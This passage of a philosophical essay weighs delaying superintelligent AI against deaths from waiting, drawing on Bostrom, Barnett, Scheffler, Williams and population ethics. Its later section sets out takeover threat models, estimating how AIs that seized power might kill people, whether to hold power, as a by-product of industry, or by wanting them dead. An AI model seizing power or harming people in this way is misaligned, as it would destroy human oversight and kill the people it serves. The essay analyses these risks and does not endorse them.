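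Longer lives change the result because the ceiling applies to each year of life. Extra wealth can improve a fixed number of years only up to that ceiling, but doubling the number of years doubles the total even if no year gets better. In the capped version, a gamble that would double everyone's remaining life is worth taking at any risk below 50%. Although Jones starts with growth and Bostrom with medicine, in both models a cautious person has a reason to accept a high risk mainly if AI would make people live much longer.

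### The ten-year delay for people now alive

Barnett analyzes a case almost identical to a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. About 63 million people die each year, and he expects this to rise to about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, 680 million people would die over ten years, or 8.3% of everyone alive. If a takeover would kill everyone, removing one percentage point of risk saves 82 million people in expectation, so the delay would lose about eight times as many lives as it saved. Even a two-year pause with the same effect on risk would lose more lives than it saved, with 136 million deaths against 82 million.

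This assumes that AI would have prevented all 680 million deaths, which can't be quite right, since some people would still have fatal accidents, for instance, or refuse treatment. The next table shows how large a fall in risk would justify the delay if AI would have prevented only some of the deaths. The last column uses Greenblatt's guess that about half of people would die in a takeover, and leaves out what would happen to the survivors.

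| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths due to the delay | Fall in risk needed if takeover kills everyone | If it kills half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 680 million | 8.3 points | 16.6 points |
| Half | 340 million | 4.1 points | 8.3 points |
| A quarter | 170 million | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| A tenth | 68 million | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |

A one-point fall is enough only if a takeover would kill everyone and AI would have prevented less than about an eighth of the deaths.

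New treatments take years to test and distribute, but this reduces the harm of delaying AI less than one might expect. If treatments reach everyone 15 years after AI arrives, a ten-year delay means they arrive in year 25 instead of year 15, and the people who die in between die because of the delay. A stronger reason to discount that harm is that medicine would also improve during the delay. If scientists could slow ageing without superintelligence, most people could wait for it. Bostrom accepts this, and gives an example in which a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years might make it sensible to launch AGI in 50 years' time. One commenter complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the harm of waiting depends so much on that likelihood.

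A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person would gain. Suppose that AI would prevent a quarter of the deaths by curing diseases, without stopping ageing, and that each person saved would live another 15 years. The delay would then lose about 2.6 billion years of life. The lower risk of takeover would save 82 million people with an average of 40 years left, or 3.3 billion years, so the delay would be worthwhile. If the treatments instead gave everyone 1,400 years, the delay would lose about 240 billion years and save about 115 billion. Barnett's conclusion is therefore much stronger if AI would defeat ageing than if it would only cure diseases.

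The size of the risk matters just as much. If a takeover has a 2% chance of happening, even a delay that eliminated the risk would save only 164 million people in expectation, far fewer than 680 million. But one of Barnett's critics expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. A fall of ten points over the decade would save 820 million people in expectation, so the delay would pass the test even if AI would have prevented every death. Two people who both put the living first can therefore disagree about a pause if they disagree about the risk.

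### Old and young

These totals combine people with very different interests. An 85-year-old may have little chance of living to the end of a ten-year delay. A child would almost certainly live to see it, and would lose far more years than the 85-year-old if a takeover killed them both before anyone had cured ageing.

Bostrom's timing formula can give very different launch dates for people with different chances of dying. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with a 10% annual chance of dying should want to launch at once, as they should at any risk below 48%. A typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, according to 2019 figures that Barnett cites, and should want to wait for about two decades. The recurring example, a ten-year delay that removes a 1% risk, is a close call even for him, because he has about a 2% chance of dying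 during those ten years. The result depends on whether AI would prevent the accidents and suicides that account for many deaths at his age.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, and many of them can't wait for better odds. But the argument depends on what makes someone badly off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have already had, and the best launch date would be significantly later.

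Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because people now spend them in poor health, which successful AI would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that their claim to centuries of extra life is as strong as a child's claim to reach adulthood.

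The averages also don't show who would get the treatment. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400-year lives and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk in the now-or-never model would be 77%. But nine people in ten would gain nothing, so no risk would be acceptable for them, even though a high risk would be acceptable for humanity as a whole. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, and several commenters pointed out that people who survived a takeover, or lived under a tyrant with obedient AIs, might suffer something worse.

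### Consent, and wishes that reach beyond one's own life

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, criticizes Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* and calls the acceleration of AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and measures their well-being instead of asking what they want. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd.

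He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more striking, because surgeons normally need their patients' permission. When a similar complaint came up in the online discussion, Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform that decision whoever should make it.

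That seems right about the analysis, but it doesn't settle whether a company may impose the risk without people's permission. Launching the system would be like performing one operation on billions of patients, some of whom would refuse it. Delay raises a milder form of the same problem, since it is also imposed on dying people who would gladly take the risk. The cases aren't quite symmetrical, though, because a company that launches a dangerous system exposes people to a new threat, while one that waits leaves them with the threats they already faced.

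Häggström's third complaint is about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that these are only calculations from one moral perspective. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. Bostrom conceded in the discussion that people might well quote the paper as a reason to hurry. But he had published the opposite analysis 23 years earlier, and the misuse of a calculation doesn't make it wrong. Still, anyone who quotes the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk is misusing it, since Bostrom says it is only the risk below which life expectancy would rise.

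The deeper problem is that existing people care about more than their own lives. Many want their children to grow up and the world to go on after them. Bostrom considers the first wish and thinks it makes little difference overall, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. These wishes can offset each other only between relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope to have children in ten years care about people whom the models leave out, and those children can't yet want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

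Another commenter tested how much a wish for the world to go on would matter by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people. The two are equally good under the simple model if survivors get 1,400 years in either case. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even a little about later generations should prefer the second, because the survivors could have descendants, yet most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Bostrom answered that carrying out a lottery that kills people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

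The same commenter then reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, a purely selfish person would wait eight months and could expect to live another 1,120 years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and could still expect to live another 1,008. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Across all the starting risks and rates of progress in Bostrom's simplest timing model, this modest concern for later people added at least four years to the wait, so launching immediately was never the best choice.

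## The view that humanity's continuation matters in itself

People can want others to come after them without wanting the universe to hold as much happiness as possible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time, but in that case other people will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because there could be so many good lives in the future. Others think we should conserve humanity because it is a valuable thing that already exists.

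The two explanations lead to different conclusions about an AI takeover, because someone who wants to conserve humanity would see a grave loss even if AIs went on to live as many happy lives as humans would have.

### Humanity as a thing of value

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts the aim of maximising the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not just as a means. On this view, the appropriate response is to try to sustain humanity. Similarly, someone who values the Siberian tiger as an end has reason to prevent its extinction, but not to fill Siberia with as many tigers as it can hold.

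This view helps people who accept the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, they can object to a painless extinction without having to say that we should create as many happy people as possible.

Frick also discusses the philosopher John Broome's "greediness" objection to neutrality. Suppose neutrality means we can't rank a world with extra happy people against the same world without them. If we add something bad along with enough extra people, we may be unable to rank the result against the original world either. A takeover that killed eight billion people and created trillions of happy AIs might then not be worse than no takeover. Counting the loss of humanity as a further harm doesn't obviously solve this, since we might still be unable to rank the two outcomes.

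The value of humanity could matter a great deal to a decision without being astronomical. Let $H$ be the value of its continuation, measured in present lives, and suppose that a takeover would kill everyone. For someone who puts existing people first, a ten-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk saves 82 million people in expectation, while up to 680 million die waiting for better medicine. If they also value humanity itself, they should accept the delay when

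$$82 \text{ million} + 0.01 \times H > 680 \text{ million}, \quad \text{so} \quad H > 59.8 \text{ billion}$$

That is about seven times the number of people alive. If AI would have prevented only a quarter of the deaths, the threshold is 8.8 billion, slightly more than the current population. Both figures are far smaller than Bostrom's $10^{23}$.

Whether AIs could preserve this value depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word, suggests that most people treat humanity more like a corporate entity, independent of its parts, than as just all living humans. Frick leaves open what its survival would consist in. A university can outlive all its present members, so perhaps humanity could continue with members who are machines. But a university continues because each generation admits and teaches the next. If gunmen killed the staff and students and then taught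 just as well in the same buildings, most of us would say that the university had ended. AIs that people had raised and accepted might count as continuing humanity, but AIs that had killed their makers would have a much weaker claim.

What we value in humanity's continuation also matters if people survive a takeover but lose power. If the value lies in the species, a comfortable population under AI rule preserves it, but if it lies in a history in which people run their own affairs, a takeover could end that history without killing anyone.

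### Projects that need later people

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), he uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, and that many activities would come to seem less worthwhile. Cancer research, for example, may not produce a cure for decades, and a cure is meant to help many people over a long time. The point of political reform, and of many books and buildings, also depends on people living in the future.

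The asteroid would kill everyone you love, which could explain most of the horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Infertility doesn't make anyone die early, but the characters become apathetic, and even sex and music lose their appeal. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" makes the weaker claim that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

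Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will soon be dead and nobody treats this as a catastrophe, but we would see a catastrophe if no new people were going to follow. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Barnett uses the same fact about mortality to argue that replacement by AIs would resemble the ordinary turnover of generations. If Scheffler is right, we accept that turnover calmly partly because we expect other humans to succeed us.

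Scheffler finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly, even if robots would care for the last generation in old age. He imagines the robots because a cynic might say that the last generation would worry only about who would care for them.

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing just as humans die out. If we mainly want our values and traditions to last, these persons might do as well as human descendants, and humans who didn't share our values would be no help. Scheffler thinks this is part of what we want, but that human survival matters to us separately. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as human survival.

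AIs would have a closer connection to our history than most imaginable species, since people make them and train them on human writing. They could read our novels and continue our mathematicians' work. But they would have no use for a cure for human cancer, and a computer that spoke a family's language perfectly wouldn't fulfill the family's wish to pass it on to their grandchildren. Scheffler also thinks we want a "personalized" relation to the future, in which we can imagine having a place among people who remember us or share our commitments. It is hard to see how AIs that had just killed those people could give us this.

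Scheffler's argument is about the value of our activities as well as our feelings. If humanity had no future and someone offered us a drug that would make us believe it had one, he thinks we wouldn't consider the drug as good as a real future, because we think the value of our activities depends on what will actually happen. Even a takeover that nobody foresaw could therefore make today's work less valuable.

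But this is a loss to people who are alive now or who lived before us, and it doesn't grow with the number of stars humans might have settled. It gives people who put the living first a reason to fear extinction beyond the number of deaths. Avoiding this loss also seems to require centuries of human future, not billions of years. Scheffler acknowledges that human life will end eventually, and people who know this still look for a cure for cancer.

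### Taking our own side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more direct preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Critics of speciesism say that "it's a human" is no better a reason for special treatment than "he's white". Williams replied that they misunderstand the preference. He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, and that the preference expresses only that humans are "more important to us" (quoted in *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical teaching notes). Williams still thought that animal suffering mattered, and he didn't use this preference to excuse cruelty.

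In his essay, Williams imagines superior but disgusting visitors from outer space. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011), an essay about animal experiments, applies his reasoning to aliens who attack the Earth, when the only question left is "Which side are you on?" An AI takeover would be a similar conflict, and someone who agrees with Williams could resist it without first working out whether the AIs would be happier than we are.

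One objection in the teaching notes is that partiality usually needs a justification, since loyalty to a friend is admirable but loyalty to a race is not. Another is that people can judge from a human point of view that humans are no more important than other creatures, so Williams's critics don't need a cosmic point of view. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against similar complaints by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

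The charge that favoring humans is arbitrary is harder to answer when the comparison is with AIs than with most animals. If what matters is a shared form of life, a friendly AI that had lived among people for decades might share much of ours, and could be on our side in a conflict with other AIs. The AIs that seized power would have no claim to our loyalty, whatever they had learned from us.

Partiality also supports a narrower conclusion than Frick's or Scheffler's arguments do. It gives existing humans a reason to defend one another, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to create more humans. If people freely chose to have no children and left the Earth to AIs, there might be no conflict in which to take humanity's side.

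### An inheritance held in trust

People now alive received laws, knowledge and institutions from earlier generations, and perhaps they hold these in trust for later ones. A trustee who gives a family's savings to a stranger does wrong, even if the stranger would enjoy the money more. If people now alive are trustees in this sense, they may use and improve what they inherited, but it would be wrong to hand it over to AIs, even voluntarily.

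The closest philosophical version concerns what we owe the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if humanity unanimously decided to end itself, it would wrong our forebears, many of whom gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that someone who makes a sacrifice for your good entrusts you with a duty to get as much value from it as possible.

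The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns makes two main criticisms in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She argues that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that the argument assumes without support that we benefit people by bringing them into existence. The case of a soldier who died to free a country illustrates the first problem. If the sacrifice was for the soldier's children, they have already benefited, but if it was for every generation to come, extinction would cut the benefit short.

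AI successors could satisfy part of this obligation to past generations. A scientist who worked to increase knowledge might have been glad for AIs to build on it, but people who built schools and hospitals for their descendants meant them for humans. We also aren't obliged to continue everything past generations handed down, which included slavery and absolute monarchy.

In a takeover, AIs would seize humanity's inheritance, so the takeover wouldn't by itself make people alive now guilty of giving it away. They could still be careless trustees if they built dangerous AIs without adequate precautions. The argument applies most directly to people who would welcome AI succession. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that this idea has gradually gained momentum, and raises the possibility that an ideology urging humanity to hand over the choice of its goals may soon gain traction.

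### Barnett's two scenarios

Barnett calls the wish to keep the species going "human species preservationism". He asks why anyone would want to preserve an abstract category rather than actual individuals or things like happiness. This question is hardest for Williams, because he treats being human as itself the reason for special concern. Scheffler can answer that actual individuals have projects that depend on later people.

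Someone who prefers Barnett's century of utopia followed by aliens to his two years of misery followed by new humans may still value human continuation very highly. Suppose the century is worth 200 ordinary years to each person, and the two years of misery are as bad as ten ordinary years are good. The utopia is then better by 210 years per person, which for eight billion people is equivalent to 42 billion lives of 40 years each. Someone who chose the utopia could therefore still value having humans come next, instead of aliens, at 40 billion lives, about five times the number of people now alive.

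Scheffler's footnote about a new species is a better test, because only the successors differ. His conjecture also gives a reason to doubt that the century in Barnett's first scenario would be a utopia if everyone knew that no humans would follow them.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested some of these attitudes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by adapting Parfit's comparison of three outcomes. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

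The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of the question. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
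|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

People's first reaction seems to be mostly about the deaths. Simply reminding them that only extinction rules out a long future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The zebra result suggests that many people already care about a species surviving, as they should on Frick's view, but that this concern is easier to notice when the victims aren't human.

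The results on sterility give Scheffler only modest support. Fewer than half of the participants thought the last 20% made the greater difference, though one might expect most to think so, because the disaster in his infertility scenario is that nobody will follow us. In the American sample, the increase over the original question was not statistically significant. But Scheffler was describing how people would react to living in such a world, which they may not be able to predict from a short question.

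In a more recent study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within 100 years would be bad. Between 6% and 9% in each sample said it would be good. The most common reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, participants considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering.

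The strength of this concern depends on how researchers ask about it. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked reducing that risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Neither study asked how people would feel if AIs succeeded us. In the 2019 utopia version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. AIs might preserve much of that knowledge and culture. Researchers could test whether people care about humans continuing or about culture continuing by describing a world where everyone becomes sterile, and telling only half the participants that conscious AIs will carry on the culture.

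## How killing the living compares with preventing future lives

The harm an AI takeover would do to people now alive depends first on how many of them it would kill. No takeover has ever happened, so every estimate of that number rests on judgement.

### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that an AI takeover would kill 50% of people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He based this on three ways in which AIs that took over might kill people. They might kill to win or stay in power, and failed attempts along the way could also cause mass deaths. They might kill as a by-product of industry, such as by building so much that the oceans boiled. Or they might actively want people dead, or want to change them so thoroughly that it would amount to killing them.

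If the AIs had no motive to spare humans, their industry would kill everyone. But sparing humans would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, so a very slight motive could be enough. That motive might be a trace of concern left over from training, or the prospect of meeting aliens who would trade for human survival. One commenter gave a toy example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to spare them, but it wouldn't give them a second star. An AI with a motive this slight might also let the biosphere die and keep people in a shelter.

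Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that something stops it from working at about 20%. The AIs might be extremely impatient, or unable to call off an industrial race with one another, or they might simply never get round to such a tiny priority. The chance that slight concern exists and is enough is then

$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

Greenblatt raises this to about 75%, because AIs might care a good deal more than slightly or might not want to expand fast. That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. The other causes add to the total:

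| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35$, or about half of all people.

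The result depends heavily on the 85%. The same commenter would put that figure no higher than 10–15%, partly because developers who had managed to make AIs care about humans for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too. At 15%, slight concern would save people from industrial expansion only 12% of the time.

John Clark Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over, and thinks either nearly everyone would die or hardly anyone would. Levin argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so the AIs would either lose or have a reason to kill the survivors. Armies and hospitals also tend to limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this to air crashes, which seldom kill about half the passengers. The comparison is loose, because passengers are all in the same crash, while people are spread across continents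 and live in very different conditions.

Levin's overall forecast is a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the first two outcomes are the takeovers, and half of people die in the second, a takeover would kill an average of 89% of people (33/37). The average would be lower if some of the remaining 63% were takeovers that almost everyone survived.

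In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

These disagreements change the stakes only by a factor of two, whereas moral views about people who don't yet exist can change them by a factor of trillions. If a ten-year delay cuts the risk of takeover from 2% to 1%, it saves 41 million living people in expectation on Greenblatt's estimate, 73 million on Levin's, and 82 million if a takeover would kill everyone.

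### People who never exist

If AIs kill someone, that person loses the rest of their life and has a complaint against the killer. No one goes without anything if the happy people who might have lived around other stars are never created. The philosopher Jan Narveson built a theory on this difference. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, quote his slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

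Most of us aren't neutral about making *miserable* people, though. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, sets out two claims that he thinks most people accept:

1. If a person's life would contain more bad than good, that is a moral reason not to create them.
2. If a person's life would be worth living, that alone is no moral reason to create them.

McMahan named this pair the Asymmetry in 1981. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating it, in 1967.

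If the Asymmetry is true, and a takeover killed everyone and filled the galaxies with happy AIs, those happy lives wouldn't offset the killings. A takeover that filled the galaxies with suffering would be far worse than an asteroid that killed everyone. Human extinction wouldn't be bad just because it prevented happy lives. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position of this kind. It holds that extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing our best for each person who does or ever will exist.

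The Asymmetry is surprisingly hard to justify. One explanation is that a wrong needs a victim. A miserable child can complain about having been born, but if a couple doesn't have a happy child, there is nobody to complain. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, thinks Narveson relied on this idea. But this explanation works only if being born can harm someone, which Narveson denied.

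McMahan later found a deeper problem with the Asymmetry. Every life contains some bad things. If these count against having a child and the good things count for nothing, then even ordinary parents need a justification for having children. To avoid this, defenders of the Asymmetry must say that the good in a life can cancel the bad but can never be a reason to create the life. McMahan finds this suspiciously convenient and admits he can't justify it.

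Risk makes the problem worse, and Thomas explains why the Asymmetry is hard to reconcile with expected value theory. Suppose a child has a 99% chance of a happy life and a 1% chance of a miserable one. If happiness adds nothing and misery subtracts something, having the child is bad in expectation. Since some future people will be miserable, the same reasoning implies that the whole human future is bad in expectation and that a painless end to humanity would be an improvement. Few people drawn to the Asymmetry want that conclusion.

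A weaker version of the Asymmetry is that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them, so the reason not to create miserable people is *stronger* than the reason to create happy ones. McMahan thinks this is more plausible, but it still implies that there is some reason to create happy people. Bostrom's estimates of the future population are so large that even if each future person counts for very little, together they outweigh everyone now alive. Those who want the living to come first therefore need the full Asymmetry, or some limit on how much future people can count for in total.

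### The non-identity problem

The best-known objection to person-affecting views, which consider only effects on particular people, starts from the fact that large choices change who is born. Suppose a policy makes life in 200 years much worse, though still worth living. The policy isn't worse for the people alive then, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit originally raised this objection, which philosophers now call the non-identity problem.

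It applies even more clearly to AI. A developer might have to choose between two designs for the minds that will fill the galaxies, one with lives barely worth living and the other with wonderful lives. Whichever the developer chooses, no mind is worse off than it would otherwise have been. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, the developer has no moral reason to choose the wonderful lives, which seems absurd.

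Some philosophers accept such results. Thomas Schwartz argued that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future. McMahan responded by recalling a joke definition of "outsmart" as embracing the absurd conclusion that your opponent has just derived from your view.

Narveson instead added a rule that nobody has to have a child, but anyone who does should have the happier of the children they could have. This rule gives the right answer about the two designs, but McMahan objected that nothing in Narveson's theory supports it, since a parent who breaks it makes nobody worse off.

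Narveson's rule also has an odd consequence for takeover. Suppose AIs kill everyone and build a fairly happy civilisation, when humans would have built a happier one. Under the rule, the AIs have chosen the worse set of successors, which is a fault. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successors, so it would involve no such fault. The asteroid would then be less regrettable, even though the takeover would be followed by trillions of good lives.

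In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every version of these views has implausible implications. "Narrow" views permit creating the less happy of two possible people, and Thornley derives further implausible results from them. "Wide" views, which resemble Narveson's rule, make the timing of choices matter to an odd degree. You may create a less happy person today and decline to create a happier one tomorrow, but if you faced both choices at once, you could not create the first and leave out the second.

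Meacham defends a person-affecting view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, and claims that it solves the non-identity problem and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Roughly, the view matches the people in one outcome with counterparts in the other, so that a badly-off person can count as harmed if their counterpart would have been better off. But it is hard to explain why someone should have a complaint because a stranger matched with them would have had a better life.

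The non-identity problem shows that we care which lives people create, but it doesn't by itself show that more lives are better. Someone could think we should choose happier successors over less happy ones without thinking we need successors at all. Even on that view, the long-run effects of an AI takeover matter, because somebody will probably inhabit the galaxies whether humans or AIs are in charge, and we can compare those two futures without assuming a duty to create anyone.

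### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or cuts lives short. They disagree about whether the state afterwards matters:

- **Equivalence views:** the badness of extinction consists entirely in how it happens, and the absence of humans afterwards adds nothing.
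- **Further-loss views:** the absence is a separate loss, of future happiness, art, science or unfinished projects.
- **Pro-extinctionist views:** the absence is an improvement, because it ends human suffering or the damage humans do to nature.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out peacefully over about 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. A pro-extinctionist would be pleased. A further-loss theorist would see a colossal tragedy, as Sidgwick did when he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

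If the superintelligence massacred everyone instead, all three groups would be appalled. Most pro-extinctionists insist that humans should die out voluntarily, and the philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction" from a "killing-extinction" for this reason. Torres, who mostly accepts an equivalence view, stresses that the view does not justify complacency. We have trouble imagining eight billion deaths, and the victims might also despair at knowing that nobody would come after them.

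In discussing further-loss views, Torres concentrates on AIs that would have no moral value, so the classification fits outcome (c), the civilisation without consciousness, better than outcome (b), in which the successors are conscious. Some further-loss theorists could see no further loss in (b). Torres points out in a footnote that a total utilitarian who thinks the new civilisation would be happier than ours would even count as a pro-extinctionist about *Homo sapiens*. But pro-extinctionists who care about suffering couldn't welcome (b) until they knew how much the AIs would suffer.

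### Bad outcomes and wrongful acts

An asteroid strike can be as bad as a massacre, but only the massacre involves wrongdoing. This distinction has limited importance for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Other people believe in constraints, which are moral limits on what we may do even to bring about a better outcome.

Critics usually aim the "world destruction argument" at negative utilitarians, who care only or mainly about reducing suffering, because killing everyone would end all suffering. Knutsson (2017) points out that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that it would be right to kill every human and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be very slightly higher. A deadly takeover with a negative $d$ is a case of this kind.

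A constraint against killing rules this out, but few people think it is absolute. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the usual view that we may not take one person's organs to save three others, but may kill one person to save billions. Suppose that the AI-run future would be 50% better than ours. In Bostrom's supercluster, that is equivalent to another $5 \times 10^{22}$ people, or over six trillion for each person killed. If creating people counts towards the benefit in the same way as saving them, the benefit overrides the constraint and the massacre is permissible.

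So a constraint with a threshold protects the living from this argument only if the benefits that can override it are limited to saving people who exist, or if the total weight of future people is capped. Someone could see some value in creating happy people and still hold that nobody may kill for its sake. This position is coherent and probably common, since hardly anyone thinks a couple could justify a murder by having enough children.

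### Imposing a risk of death

AI companies don't intend to kill anyone, but they may be exposing everyone to a risk of death, partly for other people's benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* counts such risks among the difficulties for theories that include constraints. A constraint that applied only when death was certain would permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger, but one that forbade every risk of killing would rule out driving.

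Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who asks to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. You would refuse. He compares the driver to an AI company releasing a powerful new model. The model's possible benefits are far greater than five minutes saved, but so is the number of lives at risk, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it endangers.

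Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter, such as one in $10^{30}$. But a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks should carry serious weight, though he won't say it settles the matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction we would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

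Another approach is to treat killing as worse than letting die by some factor $k$, and to multiply both by their probabilities. Take the ten-year delay again, and assume that a takeover would kill everyone. The delay spares 82 million people from being killed, in expectation, and lets up to 680 million die while they wait for better medicine. It is justified when

$$82k > 680, \quad \text{so} \quad k > 8.3$$

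If AI would have prevented only a quarter of those deaths, $k$ has to exceed about 2. If a takeover would kill only half of us, both thresholds double. Someone who refuses to take one person's organs to save three others seems to have a $k$ of more than 3. But taking the organs would be deliberate killing, and many people would use a lower $k$ for an unintended risk. A moderate constraint therefore supports the delay if AI would modestly reduce deaths, but probably doesn't if AI would prevent nearly all of them.

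The constraint applies most directly to developers, because their product would create the threat. They could not easily blame the AIs for the killing, because they would have built them. Someone who breeds a dangerous animal and lets it loose is responsible for what it does, especially if experts had warned that it might attack.

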